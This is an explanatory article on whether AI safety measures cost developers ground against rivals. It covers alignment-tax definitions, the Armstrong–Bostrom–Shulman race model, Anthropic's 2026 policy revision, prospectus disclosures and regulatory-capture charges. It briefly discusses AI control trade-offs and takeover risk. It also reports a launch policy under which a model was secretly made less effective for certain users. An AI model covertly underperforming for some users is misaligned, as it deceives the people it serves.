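# Measuring whether safety measures impose a competitive cost on AI developers

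## What counts as a safety measure and what counts as a competitive cost

The competitive cost of AI safety is what an AI developer loses relative to its rivals because it took measures to reduce the harm its models could do. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or holds back a finished model for two more months of testing. Some customers may find the filtered model less useful, and others may sign with a competitor during the two months. But few customers may notice the filter, and a bank might buy the model because of the testing. Many developers, investors and officials assume that safety measures cause such a loss. A company that expects to fall behind has a reason to take fewer measures, and a government that expects its own companies to fall behind has a reason to ask them for fewer.

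### Kinds of safety measure

A safety measure here means anything a developer does to reduce harm from its models that it would not do for sales alone. Different measures affect different parts of the business, so any losses would show up in different places.

| Kind of measure | Example | Where a loss would appear first |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing dangerous material from training data; teaching a model to refuse harmful requests | Scores on capability tests; refusals of harmless requests |
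| Safeguards in use | A filter that screens requests and answers | Running costs, response times, wrongly blocked users |
| Testing and delay | Outside testing before release | Sales lost while a rival's newer model is on the market |
| Limits on access or use | Release to vetted customers only; a ban on certain uses | Revenue from the customers left out |
| Public policy positions | Support for regulation; refusal of a government's terms | Public contracts and political goodwill |

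Public policy positions belong in the list even though they don't change the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. The risks it disclosed to investors included its dispute with the Pentagon, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Tests of a model's abilities would not detect a loss from such a dispute.

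Safety measures are harder to separate from ordinary product work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used people's ratings of answers to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to do what users asked, producing InstructGPT. They concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, this training was a more cost-effective investment than a larger model. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to do it anyway, so by the definition above most of that work was not a safety measure, while training the same model to refuse dangerous requests would be. Developers often do both in one training run, which makes it hard to separate the cost of each.

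Whether something counts as a safety measure depends on the developer's reasons for adopting it, not on its results. If a company adopts a filter to prevent harm and later finds that it attracts customers, the filter still counts. Otherwise the definition would exclude every measure that turned out to be profitable, and this exclusion would itself make safety look expensive.

### The alignment tax

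Researchers have mostly discussed these costs under the name "alignment tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano as the first recorded use. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had earlier estimated one form of the tax, extra development time, in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one careful and one cutting every corner, and proposed that the careful one would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. He argued by analogy. NASA, for instance, had written nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost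 per line. Christiano was interested in how to deal with the tax, either by getting companies and governments to accept it or by having researchers lower it by making safe methods work about as well as unsafe ones.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) measured how a safety measure affects performance by running the same models with and without a prompt designed to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Small models did worse with the prompt, but large models did better on coding.

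In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, separated three kinds of alignment tax. One is the performance tax, the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. For example, InstructGPT at first scored lower than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Leike preferred to express this tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs, when in use, to match the baseline's performance. If the model must write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100%. He puts the tax at 40% when a model must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but his own definition gives 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.

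A development tax is the money and labour that alignment takes. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and that most of this cost did not depend on model size. A time-to-deployment tax, the third kind, is the time it takes to turn a raw model into a product fit for release. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months the first time. With the data and code already available, OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months, but Leike warned that more capable models would at some point need new methods and the saving would not carry over.

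A safety measure can do well on one of these costs and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a similar division into performance, cost and date. It rates one family of proposals, training advanced models to hold human values, as very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost and weak on date.

An alignment tax compares two versions of a model or project without considering rivals or customers, so it doesn't by itself measure competitive cost. The tax becomes a competitive loss only if customers care about the ability that suffered, a rival offers it, and switching is easy. Leike thought all three conditions held for models sold to software developers, where he feared that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive. He also described a case where a huge tax might be tolerable, in which a company uses its AI systems in-house for alignment research. If the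 computing for that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise the figure to 11%, and customers wouldn't be comparing the research system with a competitor's.

### The quantity to be estimated

Write Y(s, r) for one developer's outcome, such as its market share or revenue a year after a decision. Let s equal 1 if the developer takes a given safety measure and 0 if it does not, and let r equal 1 if its rivals take the measure and 0 if they do not. Then:

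Cost of acting alone = Y(0, r) − Y(1, r)

Cost when all act = Y(0, 0) − Y(1, 1)

A positive number is a loss. The first expression changes only the developer's conduct, while the second changes the developer's and its rivals' conduct at once.

Suppose a developer has 20% of a market in which nobody filters requests. If it alone adds a filter, some customers leave and its share falls to 18%, so the competitive cost of acting alone is two percentage points. If every developer adds the filter, customers have no less restrictive product to switch to, so the developer's share stays at 20% and the competitive cost is zero. Suppose also that its share would rise to 22% if it dropped the filter while its rivals kept theirs. Then Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 1) is also two points. A measure with no competitive cost when everyone adopts it may therefore still need a law or an agreement to stop developers from dropping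 it. Race models of AI development start from incentives of this kind.

The choice of outcome affects which losses a study can detect. Market shares always add up to 100%, so when all developers act together, their gains and losses of share must cancel, even if total spending falls. If the shared filter cut total spending on AI from $100 billion to $95 billion, a developer that kept a fifth of the market would lose $1 billion in revenue. Its rivals would lose revenue too, so nobody would fall behind. This loss does not show up in market shares, and it may be mistaken for a competitive disadvantage if a study reports only revenue.

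We can observe only one of the four possible outcomes. The other three are counterfactuals about what would have happened to the same developer if it, its rivals, or both had chosen differently. Comparing a cautious company with a less cautious one can't establish these on its own. Leike gives an example from image generation. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. He notes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways.

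Researchers can partly observe the counterfactual for models, unlike for companies, because they can keep both versions and test them side by side. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This is the first expression above, with a test score as the outcome and no rivals included. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison across languages. A model may answer harmless questions badly in some language because safety training made it too cautious there, or because it never knew the language well. Comparing each answer with that of an unaligned counterpart rules out the second explanation.

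Even so, the result depends on the baseline. In human evaluations that Leike cites, people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, so the tax on usability was heavily negative relative to the raw model. But serious competitors don't sell raw models, and Leike notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. To measure a competitive cost, the right baseline is the product the developer would otherwise have sold, which is a model trained to be helpful but without the safety measure.

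Developers already distinguish between acting alone and acting together on safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy now opens with steps that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to take. Anthropic promises to promote these steps but not to take them unconditionally on its own, and it lists its unilateral commitments separately. The older policy had presented some of the industry-wide steps as unilateral commitments. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Separating the two kinds of steps is evidence that Anthropic regards some measures as more acceptable when shared, but it doesn't show how much they cost. What companies tell outsiders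 about these costs also depends on the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company had played down to investors its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

### Whose cost, and before or after the benefits

Gross cost is what a developer spends or loses because of a measure, and net cost is gross cost minus what the developer gains from it. If a filter costs $50 million a year to build and run, and earns $70 million from customers who would not buy without it, the gross cost is $50 million and the net cost is minus $20 million. The formula above yields net cost, because Y(1, r) includes every consequence of the measure, good or bad. Much of the technical literature considers gross costs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, counts both the difficulty of implementing a technique and any loss of general ability, on the grounds that developers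 are more likely to adopt techniques that score low on both. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, by contrast, contends that some techniques could improve both alignment and capability, so a developer interested only in capability would choose them.

Gross and net cost both measure the cost to the developer, which can differ from the cost to society. When a developer loses two points of market share to a rival with an equally good product, the developer is poorer, the rival is richer and customers are about as well served as before. If the rival's product is less safe, the harm that the filter was meant to prevent may occur through that product instead. A delay deprives users of a useful model for some months, and most of that loss never appears in the developer's books. Nor does most of the benefit when a measure prevents an accident or a crime. A measure can therefore cost the company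 a lot and the public little, or the reverse, so the company's figure alone is the wrong basis for a regulator's decision on whether to require it.

### The frontier between safety and usefulness

How much usefulness a developer gives up for a given gain in safety also depends on how well it already uses the available methods. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, treats each way of deploying a model as a point on a chart, with usefulness on one axis and safety on the other. Some points are worse than an available alternative on one measure and no better on the other. The remaining points form the frontier, the best trade-offs that current methods allow.

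A developer on the frontier can become safer only by giving up usefulness. Its safety budget is how much usefulness it is willing to give up, and a bigger budget moves it along the frontier. Better technique moves the frontier outward, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes moving the frontier outward by reserving expensive, specially safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such a system cost ten times as much to run and handled exactly 1% of the work, total running costs would rise by 9%, compared with 900% if it handled everything. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance.

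Many developers may be able to make their products safer without making them less useful. Suppose two filters stop the same harmful requests, but one also blocks 5% of harmless requests and the other only 1%. A company using the first can switch to the second and tighten it until it also blocks 5% of harmless requests. The company then stops more harmful requests than before and, apart from the work of switching, gives up nothing. Two careful studies of the same safety measure could therefore both be right even if one finds no competitive cost and the other finds a large one, because the developers in the first study may have had room for this kind of improvement while those in the second did not.

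Redwood Research describes two situations that the model fits. In one, a developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor it considers dangerous is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks but will make concessions to others, such as valued employees who might quit, and lets them choose which ones, up to some total cost. In both, the developer adopts the measures that reduce risk most per unit of cost. The first situation also makes it harder to infer the cost of safety by comparing companies. If being further ahead brings diminishing returns, a developer will spend more on safety as it grows stronger, so safety and success would be correlated even if every safety measure had a cost.

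According to the post, the model fails when the pressure comes from third parties whose beliefs or priorities differ from the advocate's. A company under pressure from employees who haven't thought the issue through will pick whatever calms them at the least cost. One that answers to outside risk assessors will work on the points those assessors can defend to their own audience. Legislators have to name countermeasures in advance, favour those that an outsider can verify, and contend with company lobbying. In all these cases, how much usefulness a measure sacrifices is only one influence on whether a developer adopts it, and perhaps not the main one. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover at some percentage would in principle restore the efficient trade-off, since companies would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. The post's author considers such a law implausible,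 because he or she expects companies to run risks of around 10 or 20% a year and thinks that governments which believed those figures would take far more drastic action.

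## The view that safety puts a developer behind its rivals

Some of the plainest statements of this view come from Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down unless regulators intervened, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

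These remarks rest on the argument that a developer has limited computing power, staff and time, so whatever it spends on safety it can't spend on making its next model more capable. If rivals are only a few months behind, its customers can switch to them. The lost revenue leaves the developer with less to spend on the model after that, so a small initial disadvantage could grow over several generations of models. Anthropic adds that falling behind would be bad for safety, because careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This separate claim matters only if safety measures do put a developer behind.

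### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model. It assumes that several teams compete to build the first true AI and that this AI will be extremely powerful. Each team has a skill level c, set by chance, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

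A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins. When e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. The table shows what happens as the leader increases its level of safety.

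| Leader's safety | Leader's score | Safety at which the rival would tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | None, even at zero safety | Leader wins, with a 20% chance of success |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Rival could tie only by making disaster certain, so it gains nothing by trying |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Rival takes slightly less than 0.1 and wins |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | Rival takes slightly less than 0.7 and wins |

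The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to 0.3, equal to its lead, without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With less enmity, it can be safer. To overtake a leader with safety s and lead Δ, the rival must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The rival holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. In the example, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, and can be completely safe if enmity is 0.3 or lower.

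Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's skill at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. If µ and enmity are both 1 and everyone knows everyone's skill, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams, the figure falls to 42% if enmity is halved, to 23% if enmity stays at 1 but µ rises to 4, and to 50% if µ and enmity both stay at 1 but no team knows any team's skill, including its own. The last result surprised the researchers because it means better information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is just ahead of or just behind a rival has a reason to cut corners.

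The model predicts more precisely than the general argument when safety puts a developer behind. In the example, the leader can raise its safety to 0.3 without losing anything, but above that it loses the whole prize. If both teams agree to complete safety, their scores are −0.2 and −0.5, so the leader still wins and success is certain. But the rival could then win by breaking the agreement and lowering its safety to 0.69.

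### Where real markets differ from the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that safety slows a team down. Their model shows what follows from that assumption, so it can't be evidence for it. Subtracting s from c means that every bit of safety slows a team down at the same rate, for every team and every kind of precaution. Some measures, such as replacing a clumsy filter with a more accurate one, don't slow a team down at all.

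They also assumed that the winner takes everything. AI developers today sell competing models at the same time, and a developer that falls behind keeps many of its customers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue still rose 45% from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion. A safety measure that delays a product by a month might therefore cost the developer a month of some customers' spending without threatening its survival.

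The model also has no buyers, so no team can win business by being safer, and no government or court punishes a team for cutting corners on safety. The researchers suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, merging or agreeing to hold back.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic about safety. In the model, a team's skill doesn't depend on its past results, but a real developer that loses revenue has less money for computing power, so its disadvantage may grow. A team in the model that causes a disaster loses everything it hoped to gain. A real developer bears only part of the harm its product does to others, so it has less reason to be careful than a team in the model.

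How much weight the race model deserves depends largely on whether some future system will give its owner a decisive lead. Anthropic's stated plans suggest that one will. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the core of the business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Someone who shares that expectation can accept that the model describes today's market badly and still worry about the next few years.

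### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its commitments for reasons much like those in the model. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had implied that it would pause the development and release of models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. According to GovAI, Anthropic lowered none of the protections it already had. But it no longer promises some stronger future protections, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, and now lists them as recommendations for the whole industry.

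The old commitment had exceptions. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI therefore describes the 2026 change partly as a change of default. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

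The new commitments about competitors apply mainly to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their level of protection, again delaying if it has to. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay. It has promised to delay only when it is well ahead or when its rivals are being careful too, and in the race model a leader loses nothing by being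 safe in either case.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explained his personal reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). The old policy would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed thieves within about two years. He saw no plausible way to do this without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the business so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought that some companies not far behind would see such a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", and he doubted that it would alarm governments into acting. There may be a long period when a developer cannot show that its model is safe but nobody can yet show that it is dangerous, and a company that paused then might seem to be raising a false alarm.

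Karnofsky denies that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both would be better off if neither did. The race model shows how he could be right. When enmity is 1, the weaker team in the example gets nothing in the unsafe race, and it also gets nothing if both teams are completely safe, because the leader wins. It therefore has no reason to want an agreement. When enmity is 0.5, the weaker team gets 0.5 if both teams are completely safe and 0.3 in the race, so it would prefer the agreement if it could trust the leader to keep it. Whether a voluntary pause is possible may therefore depend on how much the companies dislike the idea of each other winning.

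Karnofsky's other reason concerned honesty inside the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. He hoped the company would find it easier to report risks candidly once a bad finding no longer triggered a pause or slowdown.

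The revision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe a long pause would be very damaging if they paused alone, but it is weak evidence that they are right, because they were forecasting what rivals and customers would do. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". A company that disliked its promise for other reasons could also have blamed competitors, although GovAI's analysts, who don't work for Anthropic, agreed that the problem was real. They added that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

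Such beliefs can also prevent anyone from testing them. If every developer expects a pause to be ruinous, none will pause for long, and researchers will never see how many customers a developer would lose by doing so. Karnofsky expected no leading company to slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Anthropic did later delay a model voluntarily, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but only for weeks.

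His argument also has little bearing on less burdensome measures. Anthropic still promises, whatever its rivals do, to keep the filters and access controls that stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky reports that these took a lot of work across the company, and he isn't sure they were worth the effort, but he doesn't claim they put Anthropic behind. He wants developers to get as much risk reduction as they can for each unit of "business pain", which assumes that some measures harm the business much less than others.

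### What Anthropic tells investors

The prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that delaying models and limiting their availability could slow the company's gains in capability relative to rivals without such constraints. This warning is stronger evidence for the view than a remark in an interview, because investors can sue a company if its prospectus is misleading. The same document presents safety as a selling point.

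Investors can learn from the warning that the loss is possible, but not how large or likely it is. A developer could justify the same wording for a setback of one week or one year.

Companies also have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue if an omitted risk comes about, while listing one that never does causes the company almost no harm. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that such documents consist mostly of repetitive boilerplate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't check the size of the risks, and the cover carries the standard notice that the regulator has not judged whether the prospectus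 is accurate or adequate.

Anthropic has a further reason to include this warning. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, and the interests of people the company affects. Investors need to know that the directors may knowingly give up some profit. A company with this legal form would have to mention this even if it expected to give up little.

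### Amodei's list of costly decisions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a stronger claim the same month, listing decisions from the past year that he said had already been very costly. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company's defence of a leaked draft AI bill. Mowshowitz (2026) described and assessed the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

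Calvin had listed nine things that he thought cast doubt on Anthropic's commitment to safety. They included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, the February policy revision, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He also cited a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy revision had given the company flexibility it needed. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment and the bill better.

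Amodei's own list included:

- support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, at a time when AI regulation was politically unpopular;
- very strict filters on biology;
- the delayed release of its Mythos model;
- the dispute with the Pentagon;
- support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

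He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's examples. He also defended staying at the front of the field, because he thinks a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively from there.

Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had come at substantial cost. But he thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, had compelled Anthropic to act as it did. This changes the estimate of what would have happened without the safety concerns. Suppose a developer delays a powerful model for safety reasons but also lacks the computing power to serve it to everyone. It could not have made most of the sales it appears to give up, so the delay costs it much less than the full value of the model.

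The decisions on the list would also affect Anthropic's position differently. SB 53 applies to its large American competitors too, so the only disadvantage to Anthropic alone is whatever political goodwill it lost by supporting the law. Export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to buy advanced chips, which may help Anthropic compete with them. The gift of stock costs shareholders money without making the product worse. Strict biology filters and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies are closer to the race model, since a rival could take the customers Anthropic turns away.

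Amodei gave no figures for these costs when his reply discussed SB 53 and the biology filters. He was defending Anthropic's record to people who doubted its sincerity and would take a costly decision as proof of that sincerity, so he had a motive to emphasise the costs. The company also has a motive to play them down when it speaks to investors.

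## The views that safety pays and that its effect depends on the market

Anthropic's leaders warn that a developer acting alone could fall behind, but they have also said that safety brings in business. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company's essential bet is to "show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Both claims can be true because they mostly concern different safety measures. A year's pause keeps a product off the market, while a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from leaking customers' records makes the product better for the bank.

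Some writers on AI safety call work an "alignment windfall" if a company expects it both to make advanced AI safer and to raise the company's profits within 3 to 12 months. An "alignment tax" lowers profits over that period. Because the period is so short, a measure that prevents one expensive accident every ten years will look like a tax in most of those years.

### How safety could earn money

Customers want a model that does what they ask, and some safety research helps with that. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), Kate Jensen, who headed Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely make things up. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED that no customer asks for a less safe product. In the article, *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she compares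 Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash-test results. A buyer who learns that the carmaker improved the car after a bad test may be more willing to buy it.

The windfall argument includes a similar comparison with Volvo, which for decades advertised its crumple zones, airbags and side-impact protection. But an airbag protects the person who buys the car, while a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons mostly protects strangers. The customer therefore gains little from the filter and loses something whenever it blocks a harmless request. Even supporters of the comparison doubted that the public yet knew enough about the risks of AI for developers to compete on safety.

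Jensen's examples are not evidence that safety measures pay, because a developer would make its model follow instructions just to increase sales, as with InstructGPT. Better evidence would come from businesses that handle money or medical records, which have more reason than most to pay for protection against harm. Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, so Johnston is not neutral, but Kahn adds that independent safety tests supported the customers' opinion.

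Anthropic's prospectus treats the company's safety-focused positioning as a commercial asset. Dario Amodei has said this positioning reassures corporate buyers that Claude is less risky than its competitors, according to Fortune (2026). The same article suggests his constant talk of danger might be part of the problem. Positioning is also different from safety, because buyers respond to what they believe about a developer. A company can therefore profit from an undeserved reputation for caution, or earn nothing from precautions that buyers don't notice.

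Kahn's own reporting gives a simpler explanation for much of Anthropic's success. Claude won business customers largely because it outperformed its rivals at tasks they cared about, especially coding. The design software company Figma chose Claude to power a new product for the quality of its code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, started using Claude in its office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Customers paid considerably more for Claude than for rival models to get even a slight advantage in accuracy. Anthropic's growth alone therefore doesn't show that customers were paying for safety.

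Safety measures can also save money by preventing incidents. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $2 billion. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 2% saves an average of $60 million a year, so it is worth buying at $50 million a year. But in most years there would have been no incident anyway, so the company's accounts will show only the $50 million expense. In a study covering two or three such years, the safeguard would appear to have lost money.

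Careless conduct has already been expensive for AI developers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that authors brought over its use of pirated books, and Kahn thought the company might have gone bankrupt if it had lost in court. Copyright isn't usually considered a safety issue, but a court could impose losses on this scale for other harms too.

This incentive is weakest for the worst disasters. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose an accident did $1 trillion of damage to other people and the developer had $100 billion. The developer could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so it would have far less financial reason than the public to prevent the accident.

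Finally, a developer with a mission may find it easier to hire and keep good staff. Kahn reports that Anthropic's mission helped it keep researchers while Meta was reportedly offering some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In TIME's *The Leadership Brief*, Dario Amodei described a programme in which employees could give up to 25% of their shares to charity and the company would match the gift. The match makes the same grant of shares more valuable to someone who wants to give money away. If 100 researchers each accept $1 million a year less than a rival would pay them, the developer saves $100 million a year.

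It is hard to tell how much of this loyalty comes from the mission. Anthropic's shares were rising quickly, which gave employees a financial reason to stay. The advantage would shrink if other developers became equally careful, because staff who care about safety would then have no special reason to prefer Anthropic.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei hopes these rewards will change how rivals behave. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a careful developer succeeds in the market, its competitors feel pressure to copy its practices, and governments eventually turn those practices into law. Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Perrigo, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies after Anthropic published its own.

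The sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the other policies. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators, which could explain their similar policies. Publishing a policy is also much easier than following it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that such voluntary processes could easily give way to the profit motive. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its commitment to pause gives his warning some support.

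Competition also puts more pressure on some developers than on others. If a model keeps misleading its users, they complain and the developer hurries to fix it. A developer whose customers don't care about misuse by strangers has no such pressure to prevent it, and for some dangers a single careless developer may be enough to cause harm.

A successful race to the top would also remove the first developer's advantage, because customers could get the same protection elsewhere. A safety measure has to pay only until other developers copy it. After that, developers will keep it only if dropping it would lose them customers or break a law.

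In 2022 Amodei held back the first version of Claude for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo judged that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and said he wanted a market in which everyone had an incentive to do the right thing. Karnofsky later rejected the same comparison for a pause.

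### When safety suits the business

Thompson (2026), a technology company analyst, gives a less flattering account of why safety pays in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He thinks that Anthropic's staff, mission and business are aligned. In his account, researchers join because they want to handle a dangerous technology responsibly, and they accept aggressive commercial decisions because they see them as safety decisions. He thinks that OpenAI, by contrast, lost its lead partly because it was divided over whether to be a research laboratory or a consumer business, and that it also lost many talented people to Anthropic.

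His clearest example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic said at launch that it would secretly make the model less effective for anyone using it to develop advanced language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable protections. Anthropic later changed the policy and now openly routes such requests to an older model.

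Thompson, quoted in Reece (2026), saw the launch policy as an understandable business decision "to cut off would-be competitors", while Anthropic's employees saw it as a regrettable safety decision. Thompson thinks the employees are sincere. But if a developer's safety policies are repeatedly good for business, outsiders can't easily tell which ones it would have adopted for business reasons alone. Researchers who count every restriction that a company calls a safety measure will include some that it adopted to make money, which will make safety look more profitable than it is.

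Some of Anthropic's safety policies have suited its business less well. It said it needed to keep Fable users' data for 30 days to stop people from getting around the model's protections. Thompson could imagine the company eventually training on this data, which would improve its products. But Mowshowitz lists the problems over data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, along with disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI.

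### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics say that developers use safety to get rules that hurt their competitors. They call this regulatory capture, in which an industry or company gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of exaggerating threats to win support for rules that it was best placed to follow. In 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that issue driving licences.

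Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar charge in September 2026. Amodei had just called for the leading developers to slow down and asked the US government to mediate or grant a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could discuss safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also reportedly planning a standards body. Gomez argued that this would let "market-dominant" companies write the rules for everyone else (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). He objected to leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

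A rule can favour large companies even if it treats everyone alike. Suppose a law requires tests and paperwork that cost any developer $20 million a year. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $600 million would spend 3.3%. A standards body could also choose tests that its members already pass. And if all developers agree to slow down, a smaller company that was catching up becomes less of a threat to the leader.

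In a 2025 statement, Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also said the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies controlled from China.

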